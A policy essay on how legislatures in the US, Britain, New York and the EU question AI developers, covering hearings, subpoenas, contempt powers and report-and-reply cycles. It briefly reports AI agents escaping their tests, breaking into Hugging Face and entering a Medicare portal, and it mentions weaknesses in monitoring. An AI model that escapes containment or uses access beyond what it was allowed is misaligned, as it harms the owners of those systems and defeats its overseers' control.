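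Menin had proposed that a failed test should settle the matter, whoever ran it, but Dwyer's answer left the final judgement with OpenAI. This has some justification, since tests can be faulty or measure nothing important. A company could still promise to publish any failed test and explain why it went ahead, which would give lawmakers something to check.

Dwyer's one clear concession was that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough to keep AI safe. She said OpenAI supported specific regulation of the most advanced models. Friend supported a "comprehensive" federal framework, citing national security. A federal law might suit Google better than rules written by individual cities, so Friend's support for one did not amount to support for the council's bills.

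An oath makes lying riskier, but it doesn't help when a witness lacks the information or avoids the question. Menin also grew frustrated when she could not get direct answers about legal liability if a model causes deaths or serious financial harm. The oath may matter more later, if documents or former employees contradict a company representative's testimony.

#### The chief executive's words

Menin questioned the companies about remarks by Altman, a chief executive who was not there. In an interview Politico had just published, he said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Menin asked why the public should accept that. Dwyer, Altman's head of policy development, replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important for as many people as possible to benefit from the technology. Altman could have explained where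 he drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable harm, but Dwyer could only restate the general position.

The former employees disputed another common argument, that American companies can't slow down because China would overtake them. Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, told Menin that "China is not our only potential adversary". He thought there was a reasonably high chance that American companies were building another, an AI that does not share its makers' goals and might one day be more powerful than China. If he is right, winning the race offers little protection. The strength of his argument depends on how likely such an AI is, which the companies had declined to estimate.

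### The Senate hearing

Josh Hawley's Senate subcommittee on disaster management held its hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. The witnesses included the president of METR, whose researchers had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The senators disagreed about remedies.

A witness from an outside evaluator can be more useful to senators than a policy executive, because the evaluator has seen evidence and has no product to defend. METR's researchers had read the agents' messages, but on terms that OpenAI had helped to set. Senators questioning such a witness should first ask what the witness isn't free to discuss and what the company didn't show them. They can then ask the company about those gaps.

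The senators disagreed over remedies, and better testimony would not have settled this. Evidence can show that agents escaped from a test, but it cannot determine whether Congress should respond with compulsory audits, licences or liability, or leave the matter to the states.

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, with Hawley as its senior Republican. Altman said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He proposed safety standards, independent audits and a federal agency that would license the most powerful models and could withdraw a licence. The proposal was unusually specific for a chief executive, and the senators received it warmly. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law that included a licensing body, but Congress did not pass one. In September 2026 both senators wrote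 to Altman about agents that had broken out of their tests.

### Did members use the published documents?

Members appear to have made little use of safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports at the New York and London hearings. In New York, Graham himself brought up Anthropic's published estimates, and Friend mentioned Google's frameworks. In London, Duff Gordon used a cancelled release to defend OpenAI's record. The best-known questions at both hearings were about the law, the companies' attitude to risk and remarks in the press.

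This is a missed opportunity, because the documents contain facts that a policy executive would have to address. For example, a member could have asked Dwyer or Duff Gordon who at OpenAI had accepted the weaknesses in monitoring that the GPT-6 Astra system card reports. If neither knew, the committee could have asked for a written answer by a set date. This is stronger than an ordinary letter because the public record of the hearing would include both the request and the lack of an answer.

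The hearings still produced some new information. In London, OpenAI gave reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, and the public learned that Google DeepMind and Meta would not join their rivals in supporting binding rules. In New York, four companies answered a question about catastrophic risk, but none estimated its size. Little of this information was technical, and none of it would have let a legislator judge whether a particular safety claim was true.

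### Are hearings theatre?

Some evidence supports the charge that hearings are theatre. In November 2023, Rob Sherman of Meta and Owen Larter, then at Microsoft, appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, asked whether their companies could recall a model that turned out to be unsafe. PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* reports that Sherman replied at length about responsible use and the duties of other companies and that Larter did not reply, though it notes that the session was short of time. Both men returned to Parliament in October 2026, by which time Larter had moved to Google DeepMind.

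In 2024, after an eight-month inquiry, an Australian Senate committee complained of the "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" by large technology companies, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. Many of the questions were about using Australians' personal data and copyrighted work to train models. The committee's chair, Tony Sheldon, compared the companies' testimony to "a cheap magic trick", ScreenHub's *'Unprecedented theft'* reported.

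Lawmakers can also use hearings to perform. Byrne told Wired that he had wanted the British session to expose the companies' differences and show that nobody could rely on voluntary self-regulation. A chair who has already decided what a hearing should prove may not listen carefully to contrary evidence, such as OpenAI's decision to cancel a model at its own expense. Companies also have less reason to be candid if they expect the committee to find against them whatever they say.

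The best reply to the charge is that evading questions in public has added consequences. The Australian committee gave the companies' evasiveness as one reason for proposing that the law treat general-purpose models as high-risk, which would mean stricter tests and more disclosure. In London, MPs learned where to expect resistance when Larter refused to support a binding framework, and Byrne's committee could take the refusal into account in the report it published five weeks later.

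Persistence also helps. Stowell asked about recalling an unsafe model in 2023 and got no direct answer. When business committee MPs pursued a related question in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told them plainly that their control over a model depends on who hosts it, TVN24 reported. It would make sense to ask Sherman again, because Meta has released models that anyone can download, and it can't retrieve every copy.

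It is harder to show that hearings change policy. In Australia, a joint parliamentary committee wrote to the prime minister on 12 October 2026 to recommend independent safety audits and prompt incident reporting. On 10 November the government announced mandatory requirements on both, which it said were in line with the committee's early advice, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee probably influenced the details more than the decision to act. Ministers had already planned to introduce legislation on advanced AI by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. They were also under pressure after the discovery that an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal.

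Its final report, released by early December, calls for a standing parliamentary committee on AI. Members of a permanent committee could learn the subject and remember who had avoided which question. The British business committee is attempting something similar without creating a new body. The day after its October hearing, it announced that its inquiry into AI safety would stay open so it could track companies' commitments and return to unanswered questions. The government's position was also unresolved. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had welcomed the hearing in advance and written to Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Three weeks later, senior officials told MPs that the government still hadn't decided how or when to act.

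## Can a legislature force a private developer to appear and answer?

The four developers that answered MPs' questions in London in October 2026 came by invitation. If they had refused, the committee could have summoned them, but it is doubtful whether the House of Commons could have punished anyone who ignored the summons. The US Congress has clearer powers, and two men have gone to prison in recent years for defying it. But officials who answer to the president decide whether to prosecute.

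### The source of Congress's power

The US Constitution does not mention subpoenas, but the Supreme Court has treated the power to issue them as part of the power to make laws since *McGrain v. Daugherty* in 1927. The Senate was investigating a former attorney general, Harry Daugherty, and ordered his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio, to testify. He stayed away, a Senate officer arrested him, and the Court upheld the arrest. This leading case concerned a private businessman, and the same reasoning covers the head of an AI company. In *United States of America v. Peter K. Navarro*, a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, Millett (2026) repeated the justification that without information Congress "would be shooting in the dark".

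The power has limits. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957) the Court overturned the conviction of a union organiser who had refused to tell a House committee about other people's Communist pasts. The committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject of its inquiry. The Court also said that Congress may not expose people's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) it told lower courts to look harder at House subpoenas for Donald Trump's financial records because demands for a president's papers can upset the balance between Congress and the presidency, an argument a developer can't make for itself.

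A developer could also make a more radical argument, drawn from Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in *Mazars*. He argued that Congress's legislative powers did not originally include a power to subpoena private, nonofficial documents. No other justice joined him. If a majority adopted his view, congressional committees could no longer subpoena developers' internal records.

Until then, a committee should easily be able to show a legislative purpose. Members of Congress are already drafting bills on incident reporting and independent audits, and they need to know how developers detect incidents and who checks their tests. A demand for the private messages of an employee who had criticised a senator would be much harder to defend.

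### Why the minority can only ask

An individual member of Congress can't issue a subpoena. Committees do so under their own rules, and the majority party chairs every committee. The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August 2026 therefore also wrote that day to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), nineteen members in all, urged him to work with the relevant committees to schedule open hearings immediately, where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer "under oath" and independent experts would also testify.

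Johnson had little reason to agree to arrange the hearing. Stanciuc reported that Johnson had met OpenAI's Sam Altman in June, called the meeting very productive and described a "light touch" approach to regulation. There is no sign that Johnson arranged the hearing, and the members had no legal way to bypass him.

In the House, the majority can issue subpoenas without consulting the minority, according to *Congressional Investigations in the 119th Congress* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Bloomberg Law reported that most Senate committee chairs need the agreement of the senior member of the other party. The chair of the Senate's homeland security committee can now issue subpoenas alone.

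The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from 3 January 2027. Maggie Hassan, who asked GAO to test the chatbots, expects to chair the homeland security committee. National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027* noted that she had already advertised for investigators and for an adviser on AI security and safety. *Democrats Win Big* (2026), a briefing for companies, expected Democrats to keep the committee rule that Republicans had introduced. If they do, Hassan could, as chair, order a developer to produce its records without a committee vote or any Republican's consent.

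The same briefing advises companies to reread the letters they received from Democrats in the minority and treat them as a "roadmap". For OpenAI, that would include Greg Casar's list of nine unanswered questions. A Democratic chair could turn the list into a subpoena almost unchanged, starting with how the company classified its models before the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. More recently, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, senior House Democrats have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. A subpoena can compel evidence for an inquiry but can't impose a permanent duty to report. Congress would have to pass a law for that, and President Trump could veto it.

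The change also works against Republicans who have been tough on developers. Josh Hawley, who demanded OpenAI's internal records in September, will lose his subcommittee chair and have to persuade a Democrat to pursue the records. That may not be very hard, since suspicion of technology companies crosses party lines. In early December the Senate Banking Committee, still under Republican control, questioned Jensen Huang of Nvidia about how its chips had reached China. It also approved a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to take effect if he missed a hearing on 17 December. WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* noted that nobody audibly dissented.

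### What happens to a witness who refuses

Anyone who wilfully ignores a congressional subpoena, or appears and refuses to answer a relevant question, commits a crime punishable by one month to a year in prison. The committee first reports the refusal to the full House or Senate. If the chamber votes to hold the person in contempt, its presiding officer refers the case to the federal prosecutor in Washington.

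Peter Navarro and Stephen Bannon, former advisers to Trump, each served four months for defying the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Navarro claimed that executive privilege, a president's right to keep certain communications confidential, excused him from attending. The trial judge found no evidence that Trump had invoked it and did not let Navarro argue to the jury that he had honestly believed it applied. A developer's executive who refuses to appear on mistaken legal advice would run the same risk.

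Prosecutors can also change their minds when the government changes. Roll Call's *Supreme Court returns Bannon contempt of Congress case to lower court* (2026) reports that Trump's Justice Department sought to dismiss Bannon's case after he had served his sentence, and that it refused to defend Navarro's conviction on appeal. The appeals court upheld Navarro's conviction anyway, in July 2026. But no court can make the department bring a new case, and Trump will control it until January 2029. In September he signed the accord on self-policing with the leaders of five developers. If a Democratic House held one of them in contempt, his appointees would decide whether to prosecute.

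The Senate has a better option against a private company. Under a 1978 law, it can vote to ask a federal court to order a private witness to comply, without going through the Justice Department. It did so against Carl Ferrer, chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site that a subcommittee was investigating over sex trafficking. The subcommittee subpoenaed him in October 2015, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue in March 2016, and a judge ordered him to hand over documents that August. In January 2017, fifteen months after the subpoena, the subcommittee published detailed findings on how Backpage had edited adverts to hide signs of crime. On that timetable, a committee investigating an AI model would publish its findings after the developer had replaced the model.

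The House has no equivalent law, so a court would have to accept its right to sue. Either chamber could in theory order its own officers to arrest a witness, as the Senate did with Mally Daugherty, but neither has done so since the 1930s. Garvey (2021) testified to Congress that it had used both criminal prosecution and civil suits only infrequently.

A witness who fights a subpoena and loses can also benefit from the delay. In 2024 Ralph de la Torre, who ran the bankrupt hospital chain Steward Health Care, refused by letter to attend a Senate hearing. The Senate voted to hold him in criminal contempt, and he sued the committee. Arnold & Porter's *D.C. Circuit Reaffirms That Congressional Witnesses Must Appear to Invoke the Fifth* (2026) explains that a district court dismissed his suit because the Constitution protects members from being sued over legislative acts, and that the appeals court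 upheld the dismissal on 31 July 2026. He had complained that the hearing was meant to "publicly humiliate and degrade" him, and the judges replied that members' motives did not affect whether an inquiry was legitimate. The ruling should discourage developers from suing to stop a subpoena, but it came about two years after the hearing he missed.

Most disputes over subpoenas end before a contempt vote. Bill and Hillary Clinton resisted a House subpoena for months, then agreed to testify in February 2026 as the House prepared to vote on contempt, according to *Clintons agree to in-person depositions in 11th-hour offer to avoid contempt vote* (Grayer, 2026). A developer that is selling shares or hoping for government contracts has even more to lose from such a vote than a retired politician, whether or not a prosecution follows.

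### The New York subpoena

The New York City Council's attempt to make SpaceXAI attend a hearing was a small test of this power. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said four developers had confirmed they would attend the hearing on 5 October, most of them at the last moment, after a city lawyer warned that a subpoena would oblige them to come. SpaceXAI missed the deadline to respond, so the council issued a subpoena, according to ABC Color's *Grandes empresas de IA testificarán en una audiencia con legisladores* (2026). CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reported that the company replied with a letter saying it wanted to work with the city but would not attend.

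The council then formally notified SpaceXAI that it would ask the state's Supreme Court, which in New York is a trial court, to enforce the subpoena. TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI* reported that the company agreed to testify two days later. On 16 October Gabriela Castillo Madrid, the company's senior director of global government affairs, answered questions by video before the council's technology committee. SpaceXAI appears to have faced no penalty for missing the first hearing.

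The company lost eleven days but got a quieter session, with no rivals beside it and a representative who didn't have to travel. A former employee, Devin Kim, also testified about what sexual images the company considered acceptable. EFE's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* reported that Menin called Castillo Madrid's evidence not credible, partly because she had avoided discussing Kim's dismissal. The subpoena made the company send a witness, but Menin did not get the answers she wanted.

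Menin had been careful about using this power. In August, City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) noted that she had issued no subpoenas in her first eight months, and that losing in court could weaken later threats. Alex Camarda, of the campaign group Reinvent Albany, told the magazine that "even the threat of a subpoena can be more useful than the subpoena itself". The council may investigate only matters that concern the city, so SpaceXAI could have argued that the general safety of AI models was outside its powers. No judge had to decide this, so the next company to refuse can still make that argument.

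### Britain's untested powers

The House of Commons gives its select committees the power to "send for persons, papers and records". Committees rarely need a formal summons because most witnesses accept an invitation. A witness who defies a summons may be in contempt of the House, but the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since 1880.

MPs could try to revive these punishments, but a court might find that they breached the right to a fair trial, since the House would be both accuser and judge. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 1991 about Malta's parliament, which had punished an editor for an article mocking two of its members.

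In practice the House of Commons can only express disapproval when someone refuses a summons. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, refused to appear before the Commons digital committee. The Committee of Privileges found him in contempt. The House formally admonished him in April 2019, and he became the prime minister's chief adviser that July.

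In May 2021 the Committee of Privileges proposed that Parliament make it a criminal offence to ignore a committee's summons without a reasonable excuse. The risk is that judges trying these cases would have to examine whether a committee had behaved fairly, and MPs have guarded their proceedings against the courts for centuries. After a consultation, the committee stood by the proposal in 2022 because it had concluded that the House couldn't safely rely on its existing powers. The governments of the time did not introduce a bill.

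Even a new offence would do little about witnesses who stay abroad. In 2018 the digital committee repeatedly asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to give evidence about disinformation and the misuse of users' data, but he sent his chief technology officer instead. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, warned that he would issue a formal summons the next time Zuckerberg entered the country. That November parliamentarians from nine countries met in London and questioned a Facebook vice-president beside an empty chair marked with Zuckerberg's name. The committee later accused Zuckerberg of contempt, with no practical effect. He had testified to Congress for two days that April, so he evidently did not object to being questioned.

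The committee had more success with Ted Kramer, who visited London on business in November 2018. Kramer ran Six4Three, a small American software company that was suing Facebook in California and had obtained internal Facebook documents, which the court had sealed. Collins sent the serjeant at arms, the official responsible for order in the Commons, to Kramer's hotel to demand the papers. Kramer handed them over after he was brought to Parliament and warned that he could be fined or imprisoned.

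Collins published about 250 pages in December. They included emails suggesting that Facebook had given favoured companies access to data about users' friends after cutting off others. Facebook protested that Six4Three had selected the documents to mislead. The complaint had some force, because Six4Three was Facebook's opponent in a lawsuit, but the documents included Facebook's own internal messages, which no voluntary report would have contained. The method was also hard on Kramer, whom MPs had forced to choose between obeying their order and obeying an American judge's.

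MPs can't plan an inquiry around executives' business trips to Britain, but some AI developers are easier to reach than Facebook was. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, works at its London headquarters, so a committee could serve him with a summons. OpenAI and Anthropic also have staff in Britain, but the people who approve their releases mostly work in San Francisco. A Commons committee could not have ordered Anthropic's witness in October, Lord Booth-Smith, to attend, because he is a member of the House of Lords.

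### The European Parliament's badges

The European Parliament has even less power. Its committees of inquiry can investigate breaches of EU law and maladministration in applying it. They can ask EU institutions and national governments to send officials, but they can only invite a private company to appear. In 2012 the Parliament proposed a regulation that would have let it summon witnesses, with penalties for refusal. The regulation needed the consent of national governments and the European Commission, which objected.

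The European Parliament can withdraw the badges that give a company's lobbyists access to Parliament buildings if the company refuses to attend a hearing. Monsanto lost its access in 2017 after declining to attend a hearing about its weedkiller glyphosate. Amazon's lobbyists lost their badges in February 2024 after the company missed a hearing on working conditions in its warehouses and turned down members' requests to visit them.

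A ban is inconvenient for a developer trying to influence EU legislation, but its lobbyists can still meet members elsewhere. Attendance does not ensure useful answers either. When Zuckerberg met the European Parliament's political leaders in May 2018, they asked all their questions before he answered any, which allowed him to group them by theme and skip the awkward ones.

### Grounds for refusing to answer

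A witness who appears may still withhold information. The rules on this differ between Washington and London, and they often let witnesses withhold less than companies suggest.

| Ground | US Congress | House of Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | No right to refuse, but a committee may agree to read documents in private | The same |
| Public safety or national security | No general right for a company; a committee may hold a closed session | No general right; a committee may sit in private |
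| A pending court case | Not a valid excuse, under a 1929 Supreme Court ruling | Committees normally avoid matters before British courts, by the House's own rule |
| Confidential legal advice | Congress claims the final decision but usually respects the privilege | No formal right, though committees rarely insist |
| Self-incrimination | A person may refuse question by question; a company may not | No right to refuse, but courts can't use the answers against the witness |

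Developers are most likely to object on the grounds of trade secrets. Anthropic redacted commercial details from METR's study of how AI was speeding up its work, and a committee could ask to see the missing passages in private to check whether they ought to change the public's view of the risk. The developer would have to trust members not to leak the passages, and the Constitution protects a member who reads a confidential document aloud in Congress. A committee that wants cooperation should therefore agree in advance who may see the material and how to handle it.

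Attorney-client privilege could become a larger obstacle. King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* explains that Congress has never accepted that the privilege binds it, but that the Navarro decision strengthens the argument that it does. The judges wrote that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep their ordinary legal privileges. A developer could therefore have lawyers investigate an incident, then refuse to release the findings. But the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a committee should ask for the system logs and the names of the staff on duty instead of the lawyers' report.

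Executive privilege is a newer obstacle. In August 2026 the Justice Department concluded that it can cover a president's confidential communications with private people about official decisions. The privilege could therefore cover some of what developers discussed with Trump about the September accord. Only the president can invoke it, so a company would have to disclose records of those discussions if he did not.

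Executives of AI developers could incriminate themselves by testifying, because the developers' AI agents have broken into other companies' computers and California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI. An executive could invoke the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves, but must attend and do so in response to particular questions. Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist, invoked it more than a hundred times at a Senate hearing on Covid-19 in July 2026. Covington's *Fauci Contempt Vote Underscores Renewed Stakes of Congressional Testimony* (2026) reported that the committee voted along party lines to hold him in contempt, so even properly claiming the right may not protect a witness from a partisan contempt vote. A committee can also vote, by a two-thirds majority, to seek a court order that makes the witness answer but bars prosecutors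 from using the testimony, which makes a later prosecution harder.

A simpler way for witnesses to avoid answering is to say that they do not remember. After Jensen Huang spent a day in a closed session with House members in December, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that they most often heard "I do not recall" and "I don't know". According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), the committees questioned Nvidia's general counsel the next day, and lawmakers said that he had contradicted Huang. Members investigating a developer could likewise question the engineer who saw the first warning separately from the executive who announced the incident.

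### Compulsion and voluntary reports

A subpoena works best for obtaining records that a company already has, such as test logs, emails and drafts. It can't make a developer write a candid risk report next year. If lawmakers treat each admission in a voluntary report as grounds for opening an investigation, a sensible company lawyer will suggest admitting less.

The questioning in 2026 gives this worry some support. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their incidents, and House Democrats used them to write long lists of questions. A company that had said nothing would have received far fewer. Companies can also respond to exposure by restricting what their staff can see. Facebook limited access to some internal discussions about safety after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research and testified to the Senate in 2021. Researchers who expect a committee to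 read their messages may stop writing down their doubts, which would be worse for safety than a less detailed system card.

But both companies kept disclosing risks after the August letters. In September OpenAI published a card rating GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. These two cases can't show how a developer would react to a subpoena for its logs, because they are only two and the letters had no legal force. They suggest, though, that developers have other reasons to publish. Customers and investors read the reports. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and would have taken a legal risk by leaving bad news out of its prospectus.

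Outside evaluators are more exposed to a subpoena than developers are. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a private report that quoted far more of its agents' reasoning than the company let them publish. A committee that subpoenaed the full version from the researchers would probably get it quickly, because they have fewer lawyers and less reason to resist. But other developers would have good reason to show METR less, and the public would lose one of the few independent accounts of what happens inside these companies. It would be better to demand the report from OpenAI, which decided what to withhold.

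A committee can also give developers a reason to be open by directing its subpoenas at those that are not. New York's council subpoenaed the one developer that had not agreed to come, and Congress could do the same, starting with companies that publish little or have removed something from their latest report. If a developer dropped its section on hacking, for example, a committee could demand the test results that the section would have contained.

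## How could a regular cycle of report, hearing and reply work?

On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons business committee published *Guardrails for growth*, its report on AI safety. The British government should reply by about 18 January 2027, because departments aim to answer select committee reports within two months. Parallel Parliament's *Select Committee Reports* (2015) records a minister repeating that aim in the House of Lords in January 2015 and attributing it to the Osmotherly rules, the government's guidance for officials who deal with committees. The four developers whose executives gave evidence have no deadline, because developers aren't required to reply to committees.

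The government's deadline for replying is only a convention, and departments sometimes miss it. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *First Special Report* (2026) shows that ministers took 66 days to answer a report of 27 March. But the committee printed their full reply as an appendix to a short report of its own, so anyone can compare it with the original.

A committee can also respond to the reply. In February 2026 the business committee published the government's response to its report on economic security. The committee concluded that ministers had fully accepted only four of its 25 recommendations, according to *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2026), a page on Beyond the Vote, a website that summarises committee papers. The chair made a statement on the response in the Commons, with a minister present (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A minister who gives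 a weak reply has to face the same MPs again, but a developer does not.

Four existing arrangements show how a regular cycle can work. Three of them cover public bodies, and the fourth covers private companies.

### The Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets interest rates without Congress's approval, but it must explain its decisions to Congress twice a year. Under section 2B of the Federal Reserve Act, its chair testifies around 20 February and 20 July. At the same time, its board submits a written report on monetary policy and the economic outlook, including employment, prices and productivity. The House and Senate committees responsible for banking take turns holding the first hearing, and the chair usually appears before the other a day or so later.

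The bank normally publishes the report a few days before the first hearing, so members' staff have time to read it. The dates can shift, and in 2025 the summer hearings took place in late June. But neither the bank nor the committees have to decide each time whether to hold hearings.

This procedure was originally more demanding. Under the Humphrey-Hawkins Act of 1978, the Federal Reserve had to announce its planned ranges for growth in money and credit and explain any departure from them. Each committee also had to report its own views to the full House or Senate. Those requirements lapsed in 2000, and Congress kept only the written report and the hearings. The rule on explaining departures would suit safety frameworks well, since developers also announce thresholds in advance and sometimes change them.

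The Federal Reserve chair appears before Congress because the law requires it. Congress can also change that law, and the Senate decides whether to confirm each new chair. However, the chair doesn't reply to committee findings, because the committees no longer have to issue any. Instead, the chair answers individual members' questions, and the process repeats every six months.

### The European Central Bank

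The European Central Bank (ECB) replies to the European Parliament's findings. The EU treaties require it to send the Parliament an annual report, which the ECB's president presents and members may debate. The president also answers questions from the Parliament's economic committee about four times a year. The committee drafts a resolution on the annual report, with praise, criticism and requests, and the whole Parliament votes on it.

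The resolution can't bind the ECB, because the same treaties forbid the bank from taking instructions from EU institutions or national governments. Since 2016 the ECB has nonetheless published written feedback on each resolution, in which it responds to the Parliament's points by subject and explains what it has done, what it plans to do, or why it disagrees. The presidents of the two institutions set out these practices in an exchange of letters in 2023.

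The feedback is therefore a practice that both sides have put in writing but no court would enforce. The ECB has good reason to continue it, since unelected officials with so much power need to show that they listen. Of the four arrangements, this is the easiest for a developer to imitate, because the ECB answers every point without accepting that the Parliament can give it instructions.

This cycle is too slow for AI, though, because a developer following it would be defending models it had stopped selling. The bank publishes its annual report in the spring, the Parliament usually votes early the next year, and the feedback appears with the next annual report.

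### The Public Accounts Committee

The Commons Public Accounts Committee examines whether the British government spends money well, and it has the most thorough system for following up replies. Its inquiries usually start from a report by the National Audit Office, which has a legal right to see departments' records. The committee then questions the department's accounting officer, normally its most senior official, who is personally responsible for the spending. The Treasury publishes the government's reply to the committee's report as a Treasury Minute.

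These replies follow a fixed format that lets a reader quickly see what the committee asked for and whether it happened. For example, one entry in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* from May 2026 gives the committee's conclusion that the Ministry of Defence needed an extra £2,564,517,000 in its accounts, then the recommendation that Parliament provide it. The government agreed and said it had carried out the recommendation in March 2026.

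Other organisations can use the same format. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026), published in January, contains the government's answers to six reports and the BBC's answer to a seventh. The BBC replied for itself because it is a public broadcaster that runs its affairs independently of ministers.

The committee also checks what happens after the reply. In December 2010 the Commons passed a motion calling on ministers to explain any recommendation that they had accepted but not carried out within a year. The Treasury started publishing progress reports just over a year later. The 22nd *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* still covered recommendations from the 2017–19 session of Parliament. HM Treasury's *Treasury minutes progress report* page says that the committee will recall accounting officers if it isn't satisfied. Officials therefore risk a second hearing if they don't do what they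 promised.

Departments can still promise to act and then delay. In May 2026 the top official at the science department updated the committee on the six recommendations it had made about the government's own use of AI. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) reports that the department still intended to carry out all six but had pushed most deadlines back from early 2026 to the autumn or later. MPs could see the delay because the department had given dates.

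### Statements under the Modern Slavery Act

British law on modern slavery is the closest comparison to safety reports, because private companies write the documents and committees examine them. Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 covers companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million, wherever they are based. Each must publish an annual statement of what it has done to keep slavery out of its business and supply chains. The board approves the statement, a director signs it, and the company links to it from its home page.

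The duty is weak. A company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. The home secretary can ask a court to order a company to publish, but none is known to have done so. A 2019 official review of the Act cited an estimate that about 40% of eligible companies were not complying at all.

Committees have tried to fill the gap with publicity. In late 2018 the Commons Environmental Audit Committee wrote to sixteen fashion retailers to ask how they treated workers and affected the environment. In January 2019 it ranked them by how seriously they were taking these issues, with Amazon UK, Boohoo, JD Sports, Missguided, Sports Direct and TK Maxx at the bottom. Retailers don't want to rank below their competitors, so the ranking gave them a reason to reply that didn't depend on the law. Ministers rejected the committee's main recommendations that summer, so publicity was the only pressure on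 the companies.

Liam Byrne, the chair who later questioned the AI developers, ran into the limits of this approach in January 2025. A lawyer for Shein, a fast-fashion company founded in China, repeatedly declined to tell his committee whether the company's clothes contained Chinese cotton, and offered to write instead. Byrne told her that she had given the committee almost no confidence in Shein's supply chains. He then wrote to the London Stock Exchange to ask what checks it would make on the company. The exchange had leverage that his committee lacked, because Shein hoped to sell shares there.

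### Why the replies arrive

| Arrangement | Why the report appears | Why the reply appears | Time to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | US law | The law obliges the chair to testify, but there are no findings to answer | Immediate, at the hearing |
| European Central Bank | EU treaty | Custom, set out in letters | Up to about a year after the annual report |
| Public Accounts Committee | The committee chooses its inquiries, with help from auditors | Convention, with progress reports and a named official whom MPs can recall | About two months |
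| Modern Slavery Act | British law, weakly enforced | Publicity | No deadline |

Regular scrutiny seems to matter more than legal duty in getting good replies, because an organisation that expects to face the same committee next year has a reason to answer this year. The ECB answers resolutions line by line every year, though no law requires it to, whereas many companies ignore their legal duty to publish modern slavery statements.

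When GAO makes a recommendation to a federal agency, the agency has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what it has done about it. This requirement does not apply to AI developers. GAO's 2026 report on chatbots made no recommendations, so no agency had to reply.

### Do committee reports change anything?

The best-known evidence comes from *Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London, which studied seven Commons committees from 1997 to 2010. It compared the recommendations in a sample of reports with the government's replies and later actions, and drew on interviews with people on both sides. The government accepted about 40% of the recommendations and carried out a similar share. It was more willing to make small changes, but about a third of the recommendations for significant changes also succeeded.

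These figures could overstate or understate a committee's influence. A committee can get more recommendations accepted by proposing what ministers already plan to do, so acceptance doesn't prove influence. A rejected recommendation can still succeed later. Tony Blair at first refused a request to appear regularly before the Liaison Committee, then changed his mind in 2002. In November 2026 Andy Burnham used one of the resulting sessions to read out AISI's warning about AI.

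Russell and Benton thought that the effects of committees that are harder to measure might matter more than the others. One of these harder-to-measure effects was fear. Officials said they tested decisions by imagining having to defend them to a committee. This is probably the most relevant finding for developers. If the person who approves a model's release expects to explain the decision in public within six weeks, the committee may influence that decision even if it writes nothing.

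Newer research supports the view that follow-up matters. The government formally accepts nearly 90% of the Public Accounts Committee's recommendations, against about 40% for other committees. This may be partly because recommendations to manage money better are easier to accept than recommendations to change policy. Accepting a recommendation is also easier than carrying it out. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, researchers who analysed the progress reports called for precise completion dates, a fixed publication schedule, and rules on when a department may describe an action as "implemented". They also wanted departments to identify any part of a recommendation that they had dropped.

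*Responding to House of Commons Departmental Select Committees* (Holden Bates, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019) used the Commons' annual records of committee work to study how governments respond. The Institute for Government, a think tank, relied on more than forty interviews for its 2015 study of three inquiry bodies, one of them the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. The institute identified six sources of influence and advised committees to spend more time on the "softer" ones.

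The banking commission is a useful precedent because it investigated private companies. Parliament set it up in 2012, after a scandal over rigged interest rates. In an April 2013 report, the commission blamed three former leaders of the bank HBOS by name for its failure. Within days one of them, Sir James Crosby, asked to give up his knighthood and part of his pension. That December Parliament made it a crime for senior bankers to cause a bank to fail through reckless decisions, as the commission had proposed.

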